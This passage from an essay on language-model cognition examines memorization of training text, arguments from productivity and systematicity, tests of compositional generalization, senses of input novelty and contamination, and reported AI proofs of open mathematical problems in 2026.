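Even one part in 1,700 of the training data is a lot of text. At 0.85 bits per byte, 3.6 gigabytes of capacity could hold 34 gigabytes of ordinary text, or about 125,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. This estimate is generous, because the weights would also have to hold whatever knowledge of English makes such compression possible, but the amount would still be very large.

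In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorized text from 200 books in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They took 100-token passages from throughout each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is demanding, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance would get them all right only about once in 200 attempts.

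For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, only about 0.6% of stretches drawn at random from Books3 met this standard, but the share varied greatly from book to book. The model had memorized essentially all of *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. For most of the 200 books, the figure was below 2%. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first *Harry Potter* book, and supplied the chapter headings as it went, it produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

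The models behind deployed chatbots also hold such text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 77% of one novel from one commercial model and about 70% from another, both of which simply complied with the request. Most of their attempts, however, yielded 10% of a book or less.

A result from Morris and colleagues seems to conflict with this. In their experiments with web pages, models trained on large collections reproduced passages from the training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so all the apparent extraction came from generalization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, agree that reproducing a passage does not by itself prove memorization, but argue that a comparison with unseen text can. They gave OLMo 2, a model whose training data are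 public, the openings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training ended. It produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorized. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. Over 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that had probably been in the training data after all.

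They applied the same idea to whole books. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they took a recent book by the same author that Llama 3.1 could not have seen, removed its quotations from older works, and found the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining passage. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than that. Most of them were still too improbable for anyone to get the model to produce them in practice. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, so recitation reveals only part of what a model has stored.

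Repetition probably explains most of the difference between these findings and those of Morris and colleagues, who carefully removed duplicates from the web pages they used. Famous books are quoted, excerpted and pirated all over the internet, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorized the same much-quoted passages of *Beloved*. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model stores facts better when they appear more often in its training data.

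*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 could not have memorized close to 10% of its training sequences unless most of the memorized ones were duplicates or easy to predict anyway.

### Why a model that generalizes may have to memorize

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that good generalization can require memorization. He measures memorization by accuracy rather than by bits stored. A system has memorized the label of a training example to the extent that including the example in training raises the system's chance of getting that label right. If it labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph was in its training data and 15% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8.

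The argument starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a *long tail*, meaning that a few kinds of case are very common and a great many are rare. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species in many settings, some of which appear only once in a training set. Suppose the system can't infer the right label for such a picture from the other pictures. If the picture is an outlier that will never recur, memorizing it gains nothing. But it might represent a kind that makes up one in every 50,000 pictures, which the system will probably encounter again. One example isn't enough to tell which is true, so the system does best to memorize all such pictures, including the outliers.

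Feldman calculates how much accuracy a system loses by not memorizing. In one example, there are 50,000 kinds of case, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. If 50,000 training examples are drawn, about 17% of them will be the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, a system that doesn't memorize these examples will have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible system, which gets about 15% of cases wrong.

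This result assumes that the rare cases can't be predicted from the rest. That seems right for much of what people ask language models about. For example, a novelist's date of birth can't be predicted from other people's birthdays. The assumption is less clearly right for arithmetic, where the same rule covers rare and common cases.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on networks that classify images. They trained 2,000 networks on random selections from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and gave each photograph a memorization score by comparing the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the photographs scored at least 0.3. Removing these from training lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

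That difference is modest, but Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which memorizing one training photograph clearly improved accuracy on one particular new photograph, usually one that looked similar. Most of the new photographs in these pairs depended on a single training example. This complicates the inference from generalization to shared machinery, because a system can succeed on a new input by using one similar case it has stored, and counting correct answers cannot distinguish this from using a rule. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare cases can also help with new combinations of features.

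The same network can hold both memorized cases and general rules. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes *benign overfitting*, in which a network learns what most of the data have in common and stores the exceptions separately. The network applies the general pattern to a new input unless that input is very close to a stored exception. Storing the penguin as an exception can even protect the rule that birds fly, because the network does not have to distort the rule to fit penguins. However, an input that closely resembles an exception can wrongly get the stored answer. For example, when researchers change a famous brainteaser so that the answer becomes obvious, models often still give the answer to the original.

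Even the school method of addition relies on some memorized sums. So evidence that a model has memorized whole novels doesn't count against its having structured representations of other things. Limited storage capacity doesn't count in favour of them either.

The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 cannot have stored most of its training text, yet it predicts ordinary English far better than chance, so the same weights must help with many different passages. But this shared computation can be very crude, like ELIZA's keyword rules. A list of how often each English word occurs would take up less than a thousandth of the model's 3.6 gigabytes and would improve its predictions on almost every page. A model could also store a few thousand popular books, a large table of facts and many rules of thumb about which phrases go together, and discard the rest of its training text. All of this would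 fit without requiring structured representations of anything the text describes.

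## What it means for a competence to be unbounded

Limited storage means that a model can't be relying on a stored list of answers, but it doesn't show that the model has structured representations. Linguists and philosophers have an older argument for that conclusion, which starts from the stronger premise that the competence has no limit.

### Finite means and infinite use

In the 1830s the German scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote that language makes infinite use of finite means. Noam Chomsky, who made the phrase famous in the 1960s, argued that a speaker knows a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates an unlimited number of sentences. One rule lets a sentence contain another sentence, so "It rained" can become "Ann said that it rained" and then "Ben thinks that Ann said that it rained". This rule is *recursive*, meaning that it can apply to its own output.

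Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, applied the same reasoning to thought. They were arguing against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units, much like the networks behind today's language models. Their argument from *productivity* runs roughly as follows:

1. People can think indefinitely many different thoughts.
2. They do this by finite means.
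3. A finite system can manage it only by building its representations out of parts, with rules that can apply over and over.
4. So mental representations have parts, and what a whole represents depends on what its parts represent.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that mental processes respond to these parts. Someone who believes that John and Mary both went to the store can conclude that Mary did, because the second belief is literally part of the first. Together, these claims describe structured representation.

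Nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so the first premise must be about *competence*, which is what a person's knowledge would in principle allow. *Performance* is what the person does with limited time, memory and attention. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that people often understand more when they have extra time, a stronger motive, or a pencil and paper. This suggests that their knowledge of the language did not hold them back.

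The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland were unconvinced. They gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which a recursive grammar allows but hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have no trouble with a sentence modelled on the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built", in which each new clause describes the last animal or thing mentioned. That sentence is recursive too, so they blamed the difficulty of the first one on limited memory.

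### How the first premise assumes a mechanism

Pencil and paper can raise a person's limit, but that doesn't show that the limit can be raised indefinitely. Someone who adds three-digit numbers mentally and thirty-digit numbers on paper still has a finite limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that no argument from first principles can settle whether to treat the competence as unbounded. The answer depends on whether one already thinks that people have an unlimited ability but limited resources for using it.

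They assume an unlimited ability partly because this excludes "inappropriate tricks", such as storing every answer. Someone trying to *prove* that a system doesn't store its answers can't use a premise chosen because it excludes storage, though the assumption may be sensible for a psychologist choosing what kind of theory to build.

Block faced the same problem in defending his conversation machine. Its stored list covers only tests up to a certain length, so an objector might demand a test with no fixed limit. Block answers that people couldn't pass such a test either, since nobody could keep talking for five hundred years.

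The objector might then say that people could go on indefinitely if we ignored death, boredom and limited memory, whereas the machine could not. Block "cheerfully" concedes this, but says that anyone who spells out the idealization has to describe a language mechanism that is given unlimited memory, stays motivated and receives no signals to stop. This description assumes that people have such a mechanism and that it is separate from their memory. If memory and language processing cannot be separated, it makes no sense to imagine giving the mechanism more memory.

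People who want to infer a mechanism from behaviour can't start from that assumption, because the mechanism is what they are trying to establish.

Supposing only that people never die of natural causes doesn't rule out a machine that converses from a finite list of stored replies. If people can't erase old memories, they will eventually run out of room and stop being able to converse. If human memory held only two hundred years of conversation, a machine could repeat a thousand-year loop of replies without the person noticing. Block also imagines programmers who keep adding to the list during the conversation, so even an endless conversation wouldn't strictly prove there was no list.

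### Whether English has infinitely many sentences

Perhaps the infinity belongs to the language rather than its speakers. The usual argument is that anyone can make a sentence longer, for example by adding another "very", so there is no longest sentence and the number of sentences is infinite. *Applying Logic* (Pullum, 2012) parodies this argument by reasoning that a dog's mother was a dog, and so was her mother, so the dog must have had dogs for ancestors in every earlier generation. But people domesticated dogs from wolves only about 15,000 years ago, so the step from each generation to the one before doesn't hold all the way back, even though it looks safe wherever anyone checks it.

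Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, reports a more general point from Pullum and Barbara Scholz, that the constraints of a grammar hold whether the language has infinitely many sentences, an enormous finite number or only a few. An English verb has to agree with its subject in any of these cases, so a linguist can describe the pattern without deciding how many sentences there are.

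*Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) goes further and finds circular reasoning in the literature. Some linguists justify recursive rules by saying that there are infinitely many sentences, while others say there are infinitely many sentences because the rules are recursive. The paper concludes that treating language as infinite is a modeling choice. Fodor and Pylyshyn come close to this view in a footnote, where they allow that infinite capacity might simply follow from the theory that covers the most regularities with the fewest principles. In that case, the regularities are the evidence for the rules, and infinite capacity is not additional evidence.

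### What would follow from a truly unbounded competence

Robert Schwartz (1978), in *Infinite Sets, Unbound Competences, and Models of Mind*, argues that little would follow even if the competence had no limit. There is no fixed limit to the number of chairs a person can recognize, including chairs unlike any they have seen, so they can't be consulting a list. But this doesn't show that they apply a rule defining a chair, and few people could state one.

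Schwartz supports this with a regress argument. Suppose people did recognize chairs by a rule, perhaps by checking for legs and a seat. They can also recognize an unlimited number of legs and seats, so by the same reasoning they would need further rules for those, and so on without end. At least some unbounded abilities must therefore work without rules, and only evidence about a particular ability can show whether it depends on them.

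Schwartz adds that whether a set counts as infinite depends on how we classify its members. For example, a kitchen scale that weighs up to five kilograms, to the nearest gram, gives the right answer for any number of vases that nobody has weighed, but it has only 5,001 possible readings and doesn't represent vases at all. A language model might similarly handle an enormous variety of texts by responding to a much smaller variety of features, as ELIZA did crudely with its keyword rules.

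### Replacing "infinite" with "too many to list"

The five-step argument requires only that the model handle vastly more inputs than it could list, not infinitely many. People can check this by testing and counting. This weaker requirement still supports the conclusions that the model doesn't use a lookup table and that different inputs share computation.

However, this weaker premise no longer supports recursion. Suppose a program handles only sentences of the form "The *noun* *verb* the *noun*". With a thousand nouns and a thousand verbs to fill the three slots, it covers a billion sentences, but it can't put one sentence inside another. In *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, Kornai proposes measuring how much information a language can carry instead of counting its sentences. By that measure, languages such as Pirahã, which Kornai classes as having finite syntax, are no longer exceptions.

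The argument needs the weaker premise even more for language models than for people, because a model's limits are easy to state. Each model has a *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Millière and Buckner note that a transformer can process a longer text only if something shortens the text or splits it up. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, it is about 10<sup>510,700</sup>.

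The numbers inside a model also have fixed precision, meaning a fixed number of digits. Suppose a model predicts each token from a final state of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each. The state can then take at most

$$2^{8192 \times 16} = 2^{131{,}072} \approx 10^{39{,}457}$$

different values. There are far more possible inputs than that, so many different texts must produce exactly the same prediction. This is often harmless, since many texts call for the same next word, but it would remain true if the window had no limit.

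Strictly speaking, no language model has an unbounded competence at predicting the next token. A laptop running a correct addition program doesn't have an unbounded competence at addition either, because it will run out of memory if the numbers are long enough. We can't infer from a limit on the size of the inputs whether a machine looks up its answers in a list or works them out by a method.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks were worse off than ordinary computers in this respect. A computer can get more memory and keep the same program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. This objection is weaker against transformers, which apply the same weights at every position, so a longer text that fits within the context window gives the model more input without changing its weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether those weights still work on longer texts.

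### Abilities that come together

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an argument that even people who rejected infinity would have to accept. They found it in *systematicity*:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for other such pairs.
2. This is no accident, so it needs an explanation.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
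4. So mental representations have parts that can recombine.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast a native speaker with a tourist who has memorized a phrase book. The tourist might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps with sentences, though they do with vocabulary, because knowing the word "cat" doesn't help anyone with "deciduous conifer". The evidence for systematicity is the pattern of which abilities a person has together, which a researcher can observe in a finite number of tests.

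The first premise is hard to state accurately. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) credits the philosopher Kent Johnson with showing that the natural ways of saying that language is systematic are false. For example, swapping the nouns in "Ann regretted the delay" gives "The delay regretted Ann", which doesn't make sense. To say which rearrangements should count, we already need some account of which words can replace each other.

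*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives a counterexample to the third premise. It describes a language with only four sentences, which say that *a* or *b* stands in some relation to *a* or *b*. The most efficient way to store this language is probably a list of the four sentences, and a mind that used the list would behave perfectly systematically. But the list can't explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than only three.

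This matters less when the language is large. A model that could handle a thousand names and a hundred verbs in every arrangement would get 100 million sentences right, which would be hard to explain by a list. Even so, abilities can occur together without any recombination of parts. Schwartz describes learning to read musical notes from a few examples. The learner can then read higher and lower notes that were not among the examples because height on the page corresponds to pitch, even though no note is made out of other notes.

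Systematic behaviour over a large range is strong evidence of shared computation. Whether it is also evidence of separate parts depends on which abilities fail together. Suppose a model made mistakes in every sentence with the verb "envies", whoever envied whom, and in no others. That would suggest that it uses one piece of machinery for "envies" in all those sentences. If it stored each sentence separately, as a phrase book does, its mistakes would follow no particular pattern.

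### Testing networks on new combinations

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about a network guarantees it will behave systematically, though they never claimed that it couldn't, so researchers have had to test whether networks do. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data include "jump" only by itself, but include other verbs in longer commands such as "walk twice". The network then has to carry out commands like "jump twice".

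*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization* (2026) recounts that networks did very well on SCAN's training data but failed catastrophically on new combinations. Similarly, on COGS, a 2020 test in which models convert English sentences to logical forms, Transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training but only 16–35% on sentences that departed from them.

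The tests themselves partly explain the early failures. According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), transformers scored close to 100% on the "jump" test with more verbs in the training data. The paper also finds that COGS has unnaturally little variety in the phrases it tests, which made transformers look worse than they are. It does not claim that enough variety would bring them to human level. But if the same kind of network passes or fails depending on how many verbs it has seen, the early failures don't show that networks in general can't recombine what they learn.

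In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported training a transformer on many miniature languages, in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for things to do with them. If "dax" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. For each new language, the network sees some examples and has to interpret new phrases without changing its weights. Lake and Baroni presented the network's success as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

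Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the training, and their network got 95.2% of the test phrases right. They found that 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule forms that had already occurred in training, so the network mostly had to fit new words into familiar patterns. It also did nearly as well on unfamiliar pairings of familiar rule components (95%) as on familiar pairings (96%).

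The network did much worse when it had to chain rules together. Willkomm and colleagues gave it examples of two rules, one that reversed the order of its two arguments and one that kept it. They then asked the network to apply three rules in a row, in the order reverse, keep, reverse. When they posed the inner and outer parts separately, the network got both right 98.8% of the time. It never got the whole chain right, and usually answered as if all three steps were reversals.

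The network answered equally long chains of three reversals perfectly, so its failure is hard to blame on performance, which is how Fodor and Pylyshyn explained people getting lost in nested clauses. Performance is an even less plausible explanation for another failure. In one language, the examples together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network reproduced every example correctly, but when asked for "dax" alone it gave a single colour. In training, every word of that kind had stood for exactly one disc.

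This network shares computation across many phrases, and its answers carry a lot of information about each language's rules. Yet it doesn't apply those rules everywhere they hold. Goodale and Mascarenhas found similar failures in Lake and Baroni's model, and they argue that even flawless behaviour wouldn't have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of why minds are systematic at all. That demand is reasonable for a theory of human thought, but for an inference about one model, it would be enough to establish that the model *is* systematic, whether or not other networks have to be.

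Willkomm and colleagues think behavioural tests can show that a network fails to apply rules, but that showing it has them would require recovering the grammar from its internal states. They also note that nobody knows how well people would do on the study's hardest problems. They suspect that much larger models have the same weakness, hidden by the amount and variety of their training text. The "jump" test gives some reason to doubt this, because a greater variety of verbs almost eliminated the failure in that test.

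## Whether the inputs a model handles are really new

Willkomm and colleagues' suspicion about large models also raises a problem for step 1 of the argument, the claim that a model is competent over a vast range of new inputs. If the training text is varied enough, an input that looks new to the person typing it may closely resemble something in that text. Researchers also use "new" in at least four senses, and an input can be new in one sense but not in the others.

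### Four senses of "new"

An input has *string novelty* if its exact sequence of words does not occur in the training data. It has *hull novelty* if, when a computer represents inputs as points in space, it lies outside the region that the training points enclose. It has *distribution novelty* if it comes from a different kind of source, as when a model trained on newspapers receives a legal contract. It has *problem novelty* if no near neighbour in the training data helps to solve it. Roughly, a neighbour helps if copying its answer, or making a small edit such as changing a name, would give the right answer. Problem novelty comes in degrees because the edit needed can be larger or smaller.

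The question "Which city, dear Ottoline, is the capital of Peru?" has probably never appeared before, but a model could answer it from one stored fact. Printing a familiar exam in capital letters changes the distribution of the text but not the problems. Next month's issue of a mathematics journal comes from much the same distribution as last month's, but it may contain a theorem that no earlier work has settled.

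A problem can be new even when its wording is old. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, appears all over the internet, but until November 2026 nobody had published a correct proof.

### How much of a model's text is new

String novelty is the easiest kind to measure. Researchers break a text into *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive tokens, and count how many never occur in the training data. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did this in 2021 for small models trained on up to 40 gigabytes of text. They found that 2–3% of the two-token runs in the models' writing were new, compared with 6% in human writing, but the models' longer runs were more often new than people's.

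In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the measurement for Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens. Searching that much text for runs of every length would normally take too long, so they built an index whose search time doesn't depend on the size of the collection. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

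| Share of runs that do not occur in the Pile | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Later human writing | 5% | 98% | 100% |

Over longer stretches, the model copied more than people did. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard code, including a 64-token run that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Larger models copied more than smaller ones. The share of new 10-token runs fell to 69% when the program always picked the most likely token instead of drawing one at random.

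These figures describe a model's output, while step 1 concerns its input, but the figures still rule out some mechanisms. A system that recited whole stored replies would produce no new runs within a reply. The simplest n-gram model, which only follows a token with one that followed it in training, could never produce a new two-token run.

A program that typed at random would also produce plenty of new word sequences. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that "n-gram" written four times in a row counts as novel. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense on its own and fitted its context. The writers judged expressions with the newest wording not creative about 91% of the time. In text by two OLMo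 models, but not in human writing, newer wording was also less likely to make sense in context.

Models with similar string novelty can also differ greatly in competence. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave two OLMo models practical problems that require using everyday objects in unusual ways. New five-token sequences made up 50.5% of the smaller model's output and 52.0% of the larger one's. But on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the smaller model's solutions scored 0.28 and the larger one's 0.46.

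### Outside the hull

Some researchers use geometry to answer the charge that models only interpolate, or fill in gaps between training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as handling a point inside the *convex hull* of the training data, and extrapolation as handling one outside it. If each input is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. For pairs of numbers, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

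With hundreds of numbers per input, a point can stick out in so many directions that a new one nearly always lies beyond all the training points in at least one of them. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a theorem from 1988 puts the number of training points needed to enclose a typical new one at about

$$N \approx \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

when $d$ is large. At 100 dimensions this is already 11 trillion. It doesn't help if all the data lie along a single curved line, provided that the line bends through enough dimensions.

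Balestriero and colleagues tested photographs that a trained network had each turned into a shorter and more meaningful list of 512 numbers. The hull of a million training photographs from ImageNet contained 90% of the test photographs when they kept only 10 of those numbers, but 1% when they kept 30. They conclude that current systems are nearly always extrapolating, and that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to how well a system will perform.

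The second conclusion limits how much anyone can infer from the first. A program could store the training photographs and give each new photograph the label of the most similar one. This program would be only slightly more sophisticated than a lookup table, but by this definition it would extrapolate almost every time it ran. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, lie outside the hull but not very far outside.

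In high dimensions, new points tend to fall outside the hull of the training points even when they come from the same distribution. This happens because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost twentieth of the radius contains over 99% of the volume.

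Points inside the hull can also be hard. Suppose a system has learned whether each whole number up to 1,000 is prime, except for 97. Classifying 97 is interpolation because it lies between 96 and 98, but 97 is prime and neither neighbour is.

### Leaked questions and altered ones

Developers usually test a model on text that they have kept out of its training data. This fails if the same text also got into the training data another way, which researchers call *contamination*. Merrill and colleagues found that 2.4% of the 1,000-token documents they took from the Pile's held-out set occurred word for word in its training portion, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. They estimate that in uncontaminated text, nearly every run of 23 or more tokens should be new.

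A search for runs of text shared with the training data can't find a test question that someone has reworded. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion weights on paraphrases of test questions, and it scored about as well as the much larger GPT-4. None of the test questions appeared word for word in the training data, but each had a paraphrase there with the same answer.

Writing new questions is one remedy. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had put online in 2021. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

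Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues altered the old problems instead. For GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, they turned GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, so that a program could produce many versions of each. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. For example, when a problem mentioned that some of the fruit was smaller than average, models often subtracted the small fruit.

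Changing the numbers in a problem is a good way to detect memorized answers, but it is much less useful for detecting a memorized recipe. A model that had memorized "multiply the price by the quantity, then take off the discount" would get every numerical version right. It would use the same computation for all of them, without necessarily keeping track of what the numbers stand for. Adding an irrelevant clause is a harder test because the recipe suggested by the question's wording then gives the wrong answer.

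These results describe models from 2024. School arithmetic is no longer a hard test for the best models, some of which now solve research problems in mathematics. But the same question arises with these harder problems, because a model that solves them may have a larger stock of recipes or may be doing something different.

### Which documents an answer draws on

Researchers can also try to trace an answer back to the training documents that helped produce it. The most direct way is to retrain the model without a document and see whether the answer changes. Feldman and Zhang's image experiments worked roughly this way, but repeating this for millions of documents with a large language model would take far too much computation. *Influence functions* require only one trained model. They estimate how the probability of a given answer would shift if one document had counted slightly more during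 training, based on how the model's error responds to small changes in its weights.

Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked documents from a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

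For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For the mathematical questions, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, and many of the most influential documents demonstrated a method in formulas or code.

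This is better evidence of shared computation than a test score, because it bears on where the models' ability came from. The sample covers only part of the training data, so an answer could have been in a document that the researchers didn't rank. But it would be odd if that happened regularly with slopes and much less often with facts. The study can't establish whether the models learned a general method for slopes or one that works only on questions phrased in familiar ways.

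### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no known solution that could have leaked into a model's training data. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out of work with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running it through two independently written checking programs, which found no errors.

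Twelve days later Anthropic released a solution to the *invariant subspace problem*. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had spent decades asking whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, similarly keeps some closed subspace within itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed the proof with three checking programs.

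The audit also mentions two preprints from 2023 in which Per Enflo and Charles Neville argued that every such operator *does* have an invariant subspace. So a system that looked up the nearest published answer might have found the wrong one.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve and lightly edit stored answers. A sceptic can still point to the techniques, the people involved, and the amount of searching.

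*Known techniques.* *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement, which describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for function fields, where mathematicians had already proved the corresponding statement. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into fourteen components, including established tools such as theta lifts and Galois representations. Related results also existed for the invariant subspace problem, since Enflo and Charles Read had published counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s.

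The mathematician Roman Sauer found something similar in the solutions to more than a hundred open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric object with a related one from another branch of mathematics. The trick appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

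Sauer also remarks that human mathematicians rely on a few tricks, so reusing one hardly counts against the models. More importantly, publications show a technique applied to particular problems, and someone still has to work out how to apply it to a different one. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude proposed chaining about $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts to study a sum of length $X$, or a thousand for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Willkomm and colleagues' small network failed on some chains of only three rules, whereas a proof that Lean accepts is a very long chain of valid steps.

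Alpöge had the idea of combining two lines of thought from a simpler setting, and steered Claude to the right analogue of that setting. Claude then continued on its own, so the proof is arguably evidence about the two of them together. Human guidance is a weaker objection for the invariant subspace problem, where Anthropic credits the mathematics to the model and says that its researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

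A model that is usually wrong can still solve a problem if it makes enough attempts and a reliable check picks out the correct one. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had found counterexamples for nearly all of the most famous problems it had solved, although it could also prove difficult statements. Trial and error suits counterexamples because one success is enough. But the Riemann hypothesis required a proof, and even the invariant subspace counterexample needed one, since nobody can test an operator against infinitely many subspaces one at a time.

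Checking can't entirely replace judgement. The Lean files for that counterexample have 3,753 lines. If each line involved just one choice between two options, and Lean checked only the finished proof, blind guessing would succeed about once in 10<sup>1,130</sup> attempts. Checking each line as it arrives would rule out invalid steps, but not the endless valid steps that lead nowhere. So the model must have chosen promising steps far more often than chance, which takes information about the mathematics. How much more often depends on how many attempts it made.

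Outsiders don't have that number for OpenAI's October results. Henry Wilton complains in the same collection of reactions that the company has not disclosed how it chose the problems or how often it failed. This omission makes it harder to judge the "vast range" in step 1, because a hundred successes in two hundred attempts would indicate a much broader competence than a hundred in a million. It doesn't make the solved problems any less new.

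Some evidence counts against extreme selection. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor, recognized almost all the major open problems in Wu's field on the list. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier successes because people had named it for decades beforehand as the result to watch for. That answers the worry that AI companies advertise whatever is easy for their models, though one famous success doesn't show how often models succeed.

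### Which kind of novelty each step needs

String novelty is enough to rule out a pure lookup table, which has no entry for a string that nobody stored. Hull novelty adds nothing to this argument. Distribution novelty, which includes inputs longer than any in training, adds something only when the change of source also removes the similar training examples that would have helped the model.

To conclude more than that a model shares computation across inputs, we need problems that are new to it. Shared computation alone is compatible with a system that finds the most similar stored case and edits it, since that system uses the same machinery every time. Only problems with no stored case similar enough to help can rule out such a system.

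Even success on new inputs doesn't establish structured representation. Claude's counterexample contains a lot of information about operators but, like an adding machine's correct answers, it doesn't show which internal states carry that information. Some of the structure may also be outside the model, since a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can keep intermediate results in the text, as people do on paper with long additions.

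It is also difficult to confirm that a problem is new, because outside researchers can't search the training data of most commercial models and so seldom know what similar examples it contains. Open problems avoid this difficulty, but they are a tiny and unusual part of what people ask. A model that can solve an open problem about Hilbert spaces might still answer a question about a family quarrel by adapting a similar advice column from its training data.

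## What failures on longer inputs show

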